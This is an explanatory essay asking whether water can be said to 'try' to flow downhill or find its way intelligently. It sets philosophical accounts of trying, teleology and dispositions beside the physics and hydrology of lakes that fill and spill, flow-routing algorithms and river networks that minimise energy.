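# Can water "try" to flow downhill? Non-mentalistic notions of trying and intelligence applied to natural processes

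## The question and the words it turns on

Rain that falls on a hillside faster than the soil can absorb it runs downhill under gravity and soon gathers into channels. The University of Kentucky's *The Tao of the River* explains that water moves more efficiently in a channel than spread thin over the ground, that erosion enlarges the channels that carry flow, and that threads of flow usually combine when they meet. The resulting stream bends around boulders, pools behind a fallen log until it spills over, and continues downhill. People who watch such a stream tend to say that the water is trying to get down and that it finds a way.

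Both sentences use words that people mostly apply to one another, and most listeners take them figuratively. Some philosophers and scientists take such talk more literally, at least for some things that have no obvious mind. The question for water is whether "trying" and "intelligence" have, or could have, meanings broad enough to make the two sentences plainly true without implying that the water thinks or feels anything. This is part of an old debate about purpose in nature, and much of the disagreement is about what the words mean.

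### The broad notion

The proposal, called the broad notion here, defines trying and intelligence without reference to beliefs, wishes or experiences. A thing tries to reach an end when it has a drive toward that end and persists. A drive is a built-in tendency to change in one direction unless something prevents it. To persist is to return to a course toward the end after a disturbance. A thing is intelligent, to some degree, when it finds ways to the end it is trying to reach.

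The part about trying applies to the hillside stream only if three conditions hold. First, the low ground must count as an end, not just the place where the water happens to stop. Second, the pull of gravity must count as the water's own drive, even though it depends on the Earth as well as the water. Third, the water must resume its course after someone carries some of it back uphill or drops a stone in the channel. We can test the third condition by experiment, but the other two depend on what we count as an end and a drive. The part about intelligence adds the word "finds". A drop of paint that slides down a smooth wall reaches the floor, but nobody would say that it found a way there. Finding a way therefore requires an obstacle, and getting past it must differ in some way from merely arriving.

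Similar definitions of intelligence already exist. Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and offers a framework for systems "from physics, to biology, humans and AI". Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, define biological intelligence as search efficiency, roughly how well a system searches a space of possible solutions. They write about living things, so applying their definition to water would extend it.

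The computer scientist Marvin Minsky came close to the broad notion of trying. *6.3 Intentions and Goals*, a section of his book *The Emotion Machine*, defines a goal without using "want", "desire" or other psychology words, which only lead back to one another. The definition has three parts. Aim is a description of some future situation, plus the ability to recognise how the present differs from it. Resourcefulness is a stock of methods for reducing those differences, and persistence is a process that keeps applying them. Minsky called a machine with all three a difference-engine, and modelled it on the General Problem Solver, a 1957 computer program. The broad notion includes persistence and something like resourcefulness but doesn't require a description, so it could apply to a stream, which contains nothing that looks like a description of the valley floor.

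### Mentalistic and non-mentalistic

A word or definition is mentalistic when it applies only to things with mental states such as beliefs, desires or experiences. "Regret" is a clear case. A definition is non-mentalistic when something could meet its conditions without any mental state, as a stone meets the conditions for being heavy. People can meet such conditions too. A person is heavy in the same sense as a stone, and on the broad notion of trying, a person looking for the exit tries in the same sense as anything else that qualifies. A non-mentalistic definition can still exclude some mindless things. Minsky's account of a goal is non-mentalistic, since a computer program can satisfy it, but the stream does not seem to.

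Biologists usually use "mentalistic" as a criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists four reasons that the biologist Ernst Mayr identified for the controversy over purpose-talk. One is that such talk attributes the action of mind where there is none. Vocabulary is part of the problem. The biologist E. S. Russell, in a passage reprinted in The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, held that an organism strives to persist and to complete its development, mostly without consciousness and often without any foresight of the end. He admitted that the only words for this drive carry a psychological meaning.

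The question belongs to teleology, the explanation of things by their ends. "The stream turned left because the ground was lower there" cites a cause that was present when the stream turned, whereas "The stream turned left in order to reach the valley" cites a result that had not happened yet, which is why Mayr's list also includes backwards causation. Plato traced the ends of natural things to a divine craftsman, and Aristotle placed them in the things themselves. McShea and Babcock recall in *Elusive but everywhere* that Aristotle thought rocks fell because seeking the ground was one of their intrinsic properties. They defend a modern theory that also counts falling rocks as goal-directed. The broad notion resembles the views of writers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls teleonaturalists, who look for non-mental facts that would make claims about purpose true. Most of them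 write about hearts and wings, however, and the theory that McShea and Babcock favour has been criticised as too permissive to make sense of purpose in biology.

### Four ways to take one sentence

The sentence "the water is trying to get down" applies a psychological verb to something nonhuman. Biologists do the same when they write that fruit flies make decisions or that bacteria converse. In *1. The Problem*, a post introducing her book *Pieces of Mind*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor describes four views one can take of such verbs. The verb may be literal and refer to the same activity as in humans, literal but refer to a different activity, metaphorical, or nonsensical. Nonsense is the least promising option for water, because people understand the sentence at once. A better fourth option comes from Okasha (2022), who asks in *Goal Attributions in Biology* whether talk of organisms' goals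 might be a valuable heuristic even if it is not literally true.

On one reading, water literally tries to flow downhill, in the ordinary sense of "try". Merriam-Webster's *Simple Definition of try*, "to make an effort to do something", counts against this reading, but the ordinary word is looser than that. Holguín and Lederman (2023), in *Trying without fail*, argue from everyday usage that a person can try without effort, without believing that success is possible, and without wanting or intending to succeed. In one of their cases, a person pushes as hard as possible on a brick wall, certain that it will stand, to show the shareholders of a wall-building company how strong it is. If the wall fell, it would be strange for that person to say "I wasn't trying to push it over".

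If trying doesn't require effort, belief, desire or intention, the remaining obstacle to saying that a stream tries seems to be that it isn't an agent. Holguín and Lederman write throughout about persons, and they take the loosest sense of "try" to mark where agency starts. They also argue that whoever tries to do something tries to try to do it, and tries intentionally. It is hard to know what it would be for a stream to try to try. In *The Physical Action Theory of Trying*, Ruben describes an apparent choice between two theories, both of which involve an agent. On one, trying is a mental act, and on the other, it is a physical action that an agent directs at some result.

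Grammar offers another test. A syntax textbook from the University of Pennsylvania contrasts "seem", which accepts any subject, with "agree", which does not. Rocks can seem to get wet, but it is odd to say that they agreed to get wet. The textbook puts "try" in the same class as "agree". The ordinary-sense reading loses support if fluent speakers find "the water is trying to get down" odd in the same way, and gains support if they say it without qualification and stand by it when asked "really?". The test is rough, since the textbook allows that such restrictions have fuzzy edges and that a better understanding of animal intelligence might loosen some of them.

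Figdor would let science greatly change where such words apply. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* she argues that people may learn about minds from the human case without humans being the standard for everything else. She compares the change she sees under way in psychology to the effect of the periodic table on words for materials. In both cases, objective criteria take over from familiar examples. The cases she discusses are living things and their parts. Extending her view to water would require a scientific account of trying that covers both people and streams. Such an account would be the strongest support the ordinary-sense reading could get.

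It is much easier to make the sentence true in a new technical sense. Anyone can define "trying" by the conditions of the broad notion and then check whether water meets them. (A defender of the broad notion can instead maintain that the word meant this all along.) The risk is that the sentence becomes true but uninformative, as it would if "trying to get down" simply meant "going down". So a technical sense is useful if some things fail its conditions and people learn something by using it to classify things.

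Redefining a word is unhelpful if the new meaning has little in common with the old one. Minsky raises this concern in *7.1 INTELLIGENCE*, a section of *The Society of Mind*. An imaginary critic asks whether storms and streams might be intelligent in ways nobody has yet conceived. Minsky answers that we should not use one word for different things unless they are alike in important ways, and that streams do not seem very good at the kinds of problems people think require intelligence.

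Figdor, in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, argues against the technical reading, on which a fly "decides" only in some thinner sense. Those who hold this view must give a non-circular reason for treating the human capacity as the real thing and the fly's as a diluted version. Such a reason seems easier to find for water, since people and flies both have nerve cells and water has none. A defender of the broad notion will reply that a non-mentalistic definition leaves out exactly this sort of thing.

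"Try" could also be a metaphor. The University of Pennsylvania textbook explains how a hearer interprets a metaphor, using the example of a girl who lapped up her teacher's praise. Literally, only animals lap things up, and they lap up only liquids, so the hearer looks for a resemblance that the speaker could have meant. With the stream, the resemblance would be to a person who keeps heading for the bottom of the hill. Minsky takes this view of a ball rolling down a slope in *7.9 INTENTIONS*, also from *The Society of Mind*. He says the ball seems to try to get round obstacles, but the impression of intention is only in the watcher's mind.

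People readily see moving objects as trying to do things. A Macmillan textbook describes a 2007 experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom in which both infants and adults saw a ball that moved up a hill and rolled back as trying and failing to reach the top. Partly because of such findings, Okasha suggests that the processes theorists call goal-directed may have in common only the reaction they provoke in us. This supports the reading of water's "trying" as a metaphor less than it might seem to, because people biased towards seeing trying would see it in a stream whether or not it was there.

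A better test is whether we can do without the metaphor. According to an older version of *Teleological Notions in Biology*, those who regard purpose-talk in biology as metaphorical typically think that biology could give it up without essential change. If a hydrologist can replace "the water is trying to get down" with talk of slopes and pressures and lose nothing, that suggests the phrase is a metaphor, whereas losing some real pattern would count against that reading. Figdor also objects that calling such uses metaphorical assumes a meaning of the word that already excludes non-humans. Minsky disliked the phrase "merely a metaphor" because he thought all description works by saying what a thing is like.

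Finally, someone may use the sentence as an as-if description, which treats the water as having an aim in order to make predictions, without asserting that it has one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the best-known version of this approach. In *7.9 INTENTIONS*, Minsky writes that the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert showed that one can perfectly predict a rolling ball's behaviour by describing it as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its own energy. Minsky also calls it futile to ask whether difference-engines "really" want anything. This is hard to reconcile with his opening remark that we know the ball isn't trying. If the question has no answer for difference-engines, it is not obvious why it has one for the ball.

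The predictive reading gains support when the as-if description lets people predict correctly with little effort. A child who knows only that the water is trying to get down can work out that a gap in the wall of a sandcastle moat will leak. But the description also leads to wrong predictions, which count against the reading. Water in a hollow stays put even when much lower ground lies just beyond the rim, whereas a hiker trying to get down would climb out. Anyone who uses the description needs some physics to know which of the hiker's habits to leave out.

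Okasha reports a case in which this kind of description would hinder biological research. *Portia* spiders make their way round obstacles to reach prey and seem to plan the route in advance. Experiments show that they follow a rule of thumb, steering at each moment by whether horizontal lines are in view. Explaining their behaviour by beliefs and desires would make that rule harder to discover.

### Three questions that people run together

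Whether water tries, whether it is intelligent and whether it has a mind are separate questions.

In people, trying and intelligence can easily occur separately. Someone who keeps pushing a door marked "pull" is trying hard but not intelligently, and an intelligent person may not be trying to do anything at the moment. On the broad notion, intelligence means finding ways to an end that the thing is trying to reach, so it requires trying, but many things could try without being intelligent. Water behind a sound dam, for example, still has a tendency to go down but gets nowhere. One could therefore grant that the water is trying to get down and deny that it finds a way in any sense that deserves the word "intelligence", or settle for a more cautious label such as "proto-intelligence".

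Whether goal-directed behavior requires a mind is a separate question. Okasha points out that "goal-directed" already has two uses in the study of animals. Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel would have called an insect's flight toward a light goal-directed. Researchers who ask whether rats are capable of goal-directed action mean action that comes from a mental representation of the goal, and they use the insect as a contrasting example.

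"Trying" can change meaning in the same way in the middle of an argument. If water is trying to flow downhill in the ordinary sense, we may be able to soundly infer that it has a mind, because on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action describes as possibly the most widespread theory, an action's causal connection to certain mental states makes it intentional. We can't infer this from trying in the broad sense, since a thing can meet every condition for it without having a mental state. Someone who agrees that the water is trying in the broad sense, and then wonders whether it is cruel to dam it, has switched senses. One can also argue in reverse that a definition is faulty because it absurdly implies that a stream has a mind, and the philosopher John Searle used water in an argument of this kind.

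## How water finds its way downhill

Gravity pulls water on a hillside straight down, and the ground pushes back at right angles to its surface. On level ground the two forces cancel. On a slope, part of gravity's pull is left over, directed down the slope, and the water speeds up in that direction until friction with the bed balances the pull. The direction at each point depends on the slope there, so a cliff or lake a kilometre further on doesn't affect it.

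Hydrologists model this on computers by representing the land as a grid of cells, each with a height. The simplest programs pass all the water in a cell to the neighbour down the steepest slope. Callaghan and Wickert (2019), in *Incorporating depressions in flow routing*, put this rule at one end of a range of methods, with programs that solve the full equations for shallow flowing water at the other. The simple rule works reasonably well on steep ground but badly in estuaries and in braided rivers, whose channels keep splitting and rejoining. According to *Alluvial connectivity in multi‐channel networks in rivers and estuaries*, the low paths along such beds go up as well as down. Water can cross a hump in the bed because its flow there depends on the slope of its surface, which still falls.

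### Filling and spilling

The steepest-drop rule gives no direction at the bottom of a hollow, where every neighbouring cell is higher, so arriving water collects there. Its surface becomes level because wherever the water stands higher, it presses harder on the water beneath and pushes it sideways. Meyer (2013), in *Flooding edge or node weighted graphs*, states that when water is at rest, two neighbouring spots can have different levels only if the higher one is dry ground. The lake therefore rises evenly until it reaches the lowest point on its rim, where any additional water overflows. From there the water follows the local slope down to the next hollow, and the process repeats.

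Suppose a hollow has three passes in its rim, at 9, 12 and 15 metres above its floor. The hollow holds 1.8 million cubic metres up to the 9-metre pass, a stream brings in 2 cubic metres a second, and no water evaporates or soaks away. The lake reaches the 9-metre pass after 1,800,000 ÷ 2 = 900,000 seconds, or about 10.4 days. It then rises slightly further, until as much water leaves as arrives. If the pass is a flat sill ten metres wide, a standard formula for flow over a weir gives a depth of about a quarter of a metre on the sill, so the lake settles at about 9.25 metres, well below the other two passes.

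To predict where the lake will spill, a surveyor would measure the three passes, write down their heights and pick the lowest. The lake spills over the same pass because its surface is level and rises continuously, so it reaches the lowest pass first. This has the same effect as comparing the three heights, but no part of the water stores the number 9 or the fact that 9 is less than 12. If the upper passes were at 20 and 30 metres, the lake would behave the same way.

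The comparison between passes depends on the lake's surface staying level, which it does because water levels out much faster than the lake fills. In water 9 metres deep, a long wave travels at roughly 9 metres a second, so a disturbance crosses a lake a kilometre wide in about two minutes. If the inflow were so violent that the water stood several metres higher at one shore than at the other, the lake might spill over a pass that wasn't the lowest.

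Changing the ground changes where the lake spills, even though the water behaves the same way. If a landslide buries the 9-metre pass under ten metres of rock, the lake rises to 12 metres and spills over the pass at that height. If someone digs the 15-metre pass down to 8 metres in the first week, the water leaves through the new cut.

The same thing happened on a very large scale at Lake Bonneville, the ice-age predecessor of the Great Salt Lake. Idaho State University's *Lake Bonneville flood* puts its area at more than 50,000 square kilometres and its volume at 10,400 cubic kilometres. The lake could rise no higher than Red Rock Pass, the lowest divide between its basin and the Snake River's. About 18,000 years ago it spilled over the pass and sent enormous floods into the Columbia River system.

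Most landscapes have many hollows, some inside others. *1D and 2D Flow Routing on a Terrain* (2020) explains that a hollow fills at a rate equal to the rain that falls in it plus the flow that enters across its boundary, so a large hollow with a big catchment may spill before a small one with little inflow. Hollows can also merge. Suppose the 9-metre pass in the example leads into a second hollow whose only other outlet is at 13 metres, measured from the same floor. The water crosses the 9-metre pass and fills the second hollow to 9 metres. The two lakes then join, rise together, and spill over the first hollow's 12-metre pass, so the water gets out of a dead end without anything in it registering a mistake.

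### How programs arrive at the same route

Barnes, Callaghan and Wickert (2021), in *Computing water flow through complex landscapes*, present a program, Fill–Spill–Merge, that reproduces this sequence. It relies on a family tree of hollows that another program builds beforehand. The smallest hollows have no children, and two hollows that merge when full share a parent, the larger hollow that contains both. Fill–Spill–Merge first moves all the water down the steepest slopes to the lowest cell of each small hollow. It then passes any excess to the neighbouring hollow or, if that is full too, to the parent. Last, it works out the level of each lake. If a lake holds a volume V and covers N cells of unit area with ground heights z₁ to z_N, its surface stands at

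(V + z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N) / N.

Six units of water over three cells with heights 1, 2 and 3 therefore settle at a level of (6 + 6) / 3 = 4, so the depths are 3, 2 and 1. *A Global High-Resolution Hydrological Model* (2026) adapts the same family tree to a sphere to simulate lakes on Mars.

An older method repeatedly averages the water levels of neighbouring cells until they match, which is closer to what water does. This is very slow on flat stretches, because the computing time grows with the square of the number of cells. Barnes and colleagues estimate that 885 kilometres of the Red River of the North, or 9,833 cells on a 90-metre grid, would take about 97 million units of computing time with the averaging method and 9,833 with their own. Real water levels out everywhere at once, so it does not need the family tree.

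*Priority-Flood* (Barnes, Lehman and Mulla, 2014) describes a different program, which works inward from the edge of the map. It starts by putting the edge cells in a queue that always releases the lowest cell first. When a cell comes out, the program takes the neighbours it hasn't yet queued, raises any lower ones to that cell's height, and adds them all to the queue. It stops when the queue is empty.

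In the original three-pass hollow, which has lower ground all round it, the program works up the outer slopes and takes the 9-metre pass from the queue before the other two. It raises the lower cells just inside that pass to 9 metres, then does the same to their neighbours, and so on across the hollow. Every cell below 9 metres inside the rim has its final height by the time the 12-metre pass leaves the queue. The finished map shows the hollow filled to 9 metres, the level at which the real lake begins to spill. No lower outlet can exist, because the program always takes the lowest remaining cell with an established path to the edge of the map.

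Charles Ehlschlaeger, who first suggested the method in 1989, objected to programs that set flow directions using only a cell and its immediate neighbours, because a human expert reading a contour map uses a high-level view of where the water goes. Priority-Flood gets the effect of that view by keeping records, and a lake contains nothing like them. It stores the queue and a mark for every finished cell. A version for very large maps, described in *Parallel Priority-Flood Depression Filling For Trillion Cell Digital Elevation Models* (2016), also stores the lowest spill point found between each pair of neighbouring watersheds.

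Both the lake and the program produce the route whose highest point is lowest. Meyer gives the general rule. Take every path from a source to some other place and note the highest point on each. The smallest of these heights is the level at which a flood from the source first reaches the place:

flood level = minimum over all paths of (maximum height along the path).

To see why, suppose the flood arrived at 12 metres even though another path never rose above 11. The water would have covered that whole path when it stood at 11 metres, so the flood would have arrived before the water reached 12, which contradicts the supposition.

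The rule concerns only a route's highest point. Meyer contrasts it with the ordinary shortest path, which depends on the total length of all the steps. If a 9-metre pass leads to the sea in 40 kilometres and a 12-metre pass leads there in 2 kilometres, the lake will still drain over the 9-metre pass. Whether that is a good route depends on how one scores routes.

### Channels that steer later flow

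So far the ground has stayed fixed, but running water also wears it away. Bonetti, Hooshyar and colleagues (2018), in *Channelization cascade*, model the height z of the ground with the equation

∂z/∂t = D∇²z − K aᵐ |∇z|ⁿ + U.

The left side is the rate at which the height changes. The first term on the right is soil creep, the slow movement of soil that smooths out bumps and dips. The second is erosion by running water, which increases with the slope |∇z| and with a, the area that drains through a point per unit width. U is the rate at which the land rises.

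Creep and erosion have opposite effects on a small dip in a smooth hillside. The dip collects water from the ground beside it, so a goes up, erosion deepens the dip, and the deeper dip collects still more water. Meanwhile, soil creeps in from the sides and fills it. Which effect is stronger depends on a single number that measures erosion relative to creep. In simulations of square plots, Bonetti and colleagues found no channels when this number was below about 30. As it rose above that, one channel formed on each side of the square, then three, then five, and above about 155 the central channels grew branches. The model contains only the local balance of creep, erosion and uplift, and the rule that water from higher up has to pass through the points below, with no plan of a network.

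Once a channel exists, later rain runs into it. Do the Math's *Rivulets of Life* describes a similar effect on a sloping windshield, where drops leave paths that later drops are more likely to follow. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* gives a fluid that carves a lasting pattern into a solid surface as an example of learning and memory. The channel does preserve an effect of past flow that changes later flow, but that effect is in the ground, and the water that carved the channel is long gone. A stream therefore has memory in this sense only if its bed counts as part of the stream.

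Erosion also removes hollows. *Accelerating a fluvial incision and landscape evolution model with parallelism* (2018) treats closed hollows as usually temporary, since erosion either fills them with sediment or cuts outlets. At Red Rock Pass, the first overflow cut into loose gravel and sand, lowering the pass that had been holding the lake back. More water then flowed through and cut faster.

### River networks and energy

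Some hydrologists have proposed that river networks have the shape in which water loses the least energy as it descends. Rodríguez-Iturbe, Rinaldo and colleagues (1992), in *Energy Dissipation, Runoff Production, and the Three-Dimensional Structure of River Basins*, derived the main features of drainage networks from three principles: water loses as little energy as possible in each link, the same amount per unit of channel area everywhere, and as little as possible across the network as a whole.

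Colaiori, Flammini and colleagues, in *An Analytical and Numerical Study of Optimal Channel Networks*, explain how to calculate it. The energy lost in a link is the flow multiplied by the drop in height. If rain falls evenly, the flow is proportional to the area A that drains through the link. In real rivers larger flows go with gentler slopes, and the drop varies roughly as one over the square root of the flow. Multiplying the two gives a total of

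E = ΣAᵞ, with γ about 0.5.

Because γ is less than 1, joining streams saves energy. Two parallel channels that each drain 50 cells lose √50 + √50, or about 14.1 units, at every step downstream, while a single channel that drains all 100 loses √100 = 10. But joining streams may require longer paths. An optimal channel network is a branching network without loops in which E is as small as possible.

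Researchers look for such networks by trial and error. *Evolution and selection of river networks*, by Rinaldo, Rigon and colleagues, describes a program that starts from an arbitrary network and repeatedly redirects one link at random, keeping the change only if E falls. It stops when many attempts in a row bring no improvement. The paper calls this search "myopic" because it only explores networks very close to the current one. The search ends in a local optimum, a network that no small change improves, although a very different network might have a lower E. Another procedure accepts many changes that raise E early on and fewer later, and it can get close to the global optimum, the network with the lowest E of all.

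The myopic search matches real rivers better than the global optimum does. One test uses the share of points in a basin that drain more than a given area, which falls in proportion to the area raised to the power −β. In real basins β is about 0.43 ± 0.02. The myopic search reproduces this value, but at the global optimum β is 0.50. When the area becomes a hundred times larger, the share drops to about 14 per cent of its former value in real basins and to 10 per cent in the globally best network. Colaiori and colleagues also found that local optima resemble real rivers more closely than the global optimum does.

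Rivers get stuck because reaching a much better network would mean abandoning valleys they have already cut, and the steps in between would waste more energy than the present arrangement. *Local minimal energy landscapes in river networks* adds that only exceptional events can radically change a river's course.

Calling a river network a local optimum can mean very little, however. *Trees, networks, and hydrology* (Rinaldo, Banavar and Maritan, 2006) reports that every loopless network is a local minimum of energy loss compared with networks in which some of the flow splits off and forms a loop. Even a wasteful loopless network passes this test. The stricter test requires that redirecting any single link, without creating a loop, would not reduce E. Many loopless networks fail it. The evidence for energy saving in real rivers therefore comes from the stricter test and from the match in β.

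A river can also end up saving energy without any tendency to do so. *Cellular Models for River Networks* reports an erosion model that makes no assumption about E. In a sample run, E still fell as a by-product of local erosion, dropping almost steadily from 7,600 to between 6,700 and 6,800, where the decline became very slow.

A mathematical result makes it harder still to argue that rivers are driven toward least energy. Hooshyar, Anand and Porporato (2019), in *Variational Analysis of Landscape Elevation and Drainage Networks*, studied the steady landscapes that an equation like the one above produces when soil creep is negligible. Compared with slight variations that also balance erosion against uplift, the steady landscape has the lowest average height if the exponent m in the erosion term is between 0 and 1, and the highest if m is greater than 1. Average height is proportional to the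 average potential energy of the water on the surface, so whether the landscape minimises or maximises that energy depends on a detail of how water erodes soil. Networks that look natural appear in both cases.

The energy principle is still useful for prediction. Strong and Mudd (2022) used it in *Explaining the climate sensitivity of junction geometry in global river networks* to explain much of the variation in the angles at which rivers meet, including how those angles change with climate. The principle did not explain why small tributaries tend to join large rivers on the outside of big bends.

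### Where the route-finding fails

Some water never flows out of its hollow. A lake loses more to evaporation as it spreads, and if the loss equals the inflow before the surface reaches a pass, the lake stops rising. Evaporation keeps the Great Salt Lake from overflowing today, though its basin once did overflow. It would not stop the lake in the example. If a metre of water evaporates each year, a lake would have to cover about 63 square kilometres to lose 2 cubic metres a second, but a lake 9 metres deep with vertical sides would cover only 0.2 square kilometres when holding 1.8 million cubic metres. In a flatter and drier place, though, the water could stay one metre below a pass for thousands of years.

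Water also doesn't climb out of a hollow by itself. It rises in a pipe or a spring when higher water behind it pushes it up, and a lake rises only because more water keeps coming in from above. A stream's momentum can carry it uphill, but at 3 metres a second it gains less than half a metre. A siphon can carry water over a rim and down to lower ground, but only if the tube is already full and its top is no more than about 10 metres above the lake. So still water in a hollow will not make the short climb that would let it descend much further. The psychologist William James used detours of this general kind to distinguish minds from magnets.

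Finally, water does not respond to ground it has not reached. A dam can slow a river for some distance upstream, but only because the continuous water behind the dam transmits pressure back. Dry land beyond a pass has no such effect. If the 9-metre pass leads to a desert basin and the 12-metre pass leads to the sea, the lake spills into the desert. As long as evaporation there keeps up with the inflow, none of the spilled water will run down to the sea.

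## What a drive is in a thing without a mind

Hunger and fear move animals to act. Water has no such states, so if it has a drive, something in physics must be what moves it.

### Force and friction

The obvious candidate is force. Physicists describe gravity by means of potential energy, the energy a thing has because of its position. A kilogram of water gains 9.8 joules of it for every metre that someone lifts it. The force at any point is the downhill slope of this energy:

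F = −dU/dx

Here U is the potential energy, x is the distance along the path, and the minus sign means that the force points towards lower energy. If a stream bed drops one metre over ten metres of its length, a kilogram of water loses 9.8 joules along that stretch, so the force along the bed is 9.8 / 10 = 0.98 newtons.

Water behind a dam pushes on the wall even when nothing moves. Nine metres below the surface, the force on each square metre is about 88,000 newtons, and it lasts as long as the dam holds. This fits the idea of a tendency that something is blocking.

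But a force alone doesn't take a thing to any particular end. The Earth's gravity constantly pulls on the Moon with nothing in the way, yet the Moon never comes down, because it is also moving sideways. Water on a frictionless bed wouldn't settle either. It would flow through the bottom of the valley, rise to its starting height on the far side, and keep going back and forth forever. Gravity pulls real water downhill, and the water settles there because friction turns its energy of motion into heat, which spreads out and doesn't collect again to push the water back up. The best modern candidate for water's drive is therefore the tendency of its mechanical energy (potential energy plus energy of motion) to decrease.

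This drive pushes water down the local slope and ceases at the bottom of a hollow. It has no destination, so anyone who claims that the valley or the sea is the water's goal needs a richer account.

### Natural places

Aristotle distinguished nature, a source of movement within a thing, from force, a source of movement outside it. A stone falls by nature, and throwing it downward only speeds it up. In his account, natural movement also has a destination. *On the Heavens* describes a body's movement to its own place as "motion towards its own form", meaning that the body has become fully what it is when it arrives.

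In *Why Does Earth Move to the Centre?*, Matthen reconstructs how this works. Earth, the element, is by definition what rests at the centre of the universe. A displaced clod has a tendency to be at rest there. It can't get there without travelling, so it also has a tendency to move towards the centre, and this second tendency ends when the clod arrives. On Matthen's reading, water has the same resting place but a weaker impetus, and it forms a layer on top of the earth because the earth is in its way.

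Mary Louise Gill, by contrast, takes Aristotle to mean that downward movement defines the element, and that a clod at the centre stops only because other clods press in on it from every side. Matthen objects that the clod would then be stuck, like a car in traffic, rather than resting by nature. On Matthen's reading, low ground could likewise be an end for the hillside stream, whereas on Gill's it is where the water gets stuck.

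Even a natural resting place may not be a goal. Matthen argues that the centre doesn't attract the clod, and that a clod has no purpose, because for Aristotle only things with souls have a good to pursue. Kinlaw (2008) disagrees in *Elemental Teleology and an Interpretation of the Rainfall Example in Physics 2.8*, arguing that the elements do have an end, which is simply to reach their proper places. Scharle writes in *Man from man but not bed from bed* that most scholars limit Aristotle's natural teleology to plants and animals, though some include the elements insofar as they play a part in the lives of organisms.

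Rain is the standard test case, because Aristotle discusses opponents who use it to argue against purpose in nature. They say that vapour rises, cools and must fall as water, and that it is a coincidence if the wheat then grows or rots on the threshing floor. Olesiak (2015), in *Necessity and the physicalist account in Aristotle's Physics*, concludes that rain could have an end only in a weak sense, because it lacks a nature of its own. An acorn, by contrast, has a single inner principle that starts, directs and eventually stops its growth.

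Aristotle also denied that heavy things move themselves. An animal that can start walking can also stop itself, but a falling stone can't. He partly attributed the motion to whatever removes the obstacle, such as a person who pulls a pillar from under a roof. The stone contains a source of being moved, which is less than most people mean by a drive.

Later physicists abandoned the idea of natural places. Aristotle claimed that if someone moved the Earth to where the Moon is, loose pieces of earth would still travel to the Earth's old position. They would actually fall towards the Earth wherever it was. In 1831 the English astronomer John Herschel wrote admiringly of an experiment that Francis Bacon had proposed to find out whether heavy bodies fall because of some mechanism of their own or because the Earth's mass attracts them. If the Earth attracts them, its pull should be weaker higher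 up, so Bacon suggested carrying a weight-driven clock up a steeple and comparing it with a spring-driven one. Gravity does weaken with height, but only by about 0.03 per cent per kilometre.

### Will without knowledge

The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer accepted the physics of gravity, but he also thought that we know one force from within, our own willing, and that the same thing underlies every other force in nature. Water rushing towards the sea was one of his examples, though he did not think that a river knows where the sea is. The chapter *On the Objectivation of the Will in Nature Devoid of Cognition* describes the will as a blind power that makes plants bud, gives crystals their regular shape, and appears as gravity in even the crudest matter.

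This sounds very close to the broad notion, since it allows striving without belief or foresight. But nothing about water could show whether it is true. Schopenhauer held that metaphysics never interrupts physics and takes over only at the original forces, where causal explanation ends. An engineer who accepts the theory will calculate the same flow over a dam as one who rejects it. The case for the theory therefore rests entirely on generalising from human willing to everything else, which is a lot to infer from one example.

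It is also unclear what remains of willing without knowledge, aims or feelings. If some trace of experience remains, Schopenhauer's account is mentalistic, because it gives water a share of mind. If nothing remains, "will" seems to be another word for force. Schopenhauer would answer that we understand will better than force, so describing gravity as will explains the less familiar thing by the more familiar one. But will is familiar to us because of how it feels, and a non-mentalistic definition has to leave that feeling out.

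### Directed at something that hasn't happened

A thought can be about a unicorn even though unicorns don't exist. Philosophers call this directedness intentionality, and since Franz Brentano's work of 1874 many have regarded it as what separates minds from everything else. But things without minds have dispositions, which are tendencies to do something in the right conditions, and these also seem to be directed at something that may never happen (their "manifestation"). Salt, for example, has a tendency to dissolve in water even if it is never put in water.

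Martin and Pfeifer (1986), in *Intentionality and the non-psychological*, argued that current accounts of intentionality failed to distinguish it from the ordinary causal dispositions of inorganic objects. They called this "a quick road to panpsychism", the view that mind is everywhere, and concluded that philosophers needed a better account. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the mark of the dispositional*, accepted that dispositions are directed and gave up the link between intentionality and mind. George Molnar similarly held that physical powers are directed at their manifestations without representing them.

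Water behind a dam fits this view quite well. It has a disposition to run down to the valley even if the dam holds forever. The disposition is also unspecific, as wants can be. A person can want a sandwich without wanting any particular one, and the water would leave through any low enough gap.

The comparison fails for another traditional mark of intentionality, sensitivity to description. Suppose some coins are buried at the lowest pass above a lake. A hiker who doesn't know this may want to leave by the lowest pass without wanting to leave by the place with the coins. The lake is disposed to spill over that spot however anyone describes it. Place thought that this sensitivity belongs to what people say, or might say, and so isn't a mark of mental states. Still, the hiker can be wrong about which pass is lowest because the hiker has a view of the passes. If the lake spills over a pass that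 the hiker thinks is the wrong one, the lake hasn't made an error.

One can also treat directedness as a product of how we describe things. Mumford (1999), in *Intentionality and the physical*, warned that talk of physical intentionality suggests panpsychism, and argued that a functionalist account, which identifies a disposition by its causal role, has the same advantages without that danger. In the simplest version of this approach, saying that water in a reservoir is "directed at" the valley means only that it would flow there if someone opened the gate. Martin objected to translations of this sort. If a device is set to freeze the reservoir solid the instant the gate opens, the water has a disposition to flow now, although it would not flow if someone opened the gate. So there may be more to a disposition than a simple "if" sentence can express, but it doesn't follow that the extra part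 is mental.

Even if directedness is real, it is not enough for a drive. A wine glass on a shelf has a disposition to break, but nobody would say it is trying to. The glass does nothing towards breaking until someone knocks it, whereas the water in the reservoir is already pushing on the dam. A drive has to act even while something blocks it. The force account already includes this requirement, and the language of directedness adds nothing to it.

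### Least action and the look of foresight

There is a principle in physics that seems to give matter knowledge of where it is going. In the 1740s the French mathematician Pierre Louis Maupertuis proposed that nature always spends as little as possible of a quantity called action, and he took this economy as evidence of God's wisdom. In the modern version, one takes a thing's energy of motion K minus its potential energy U at each moment, and adds up the result over the whole trip:

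S = ∫ (K − U) dt

In simple cases, the path an object follows has less action than any other path with the same start, finish and duration.

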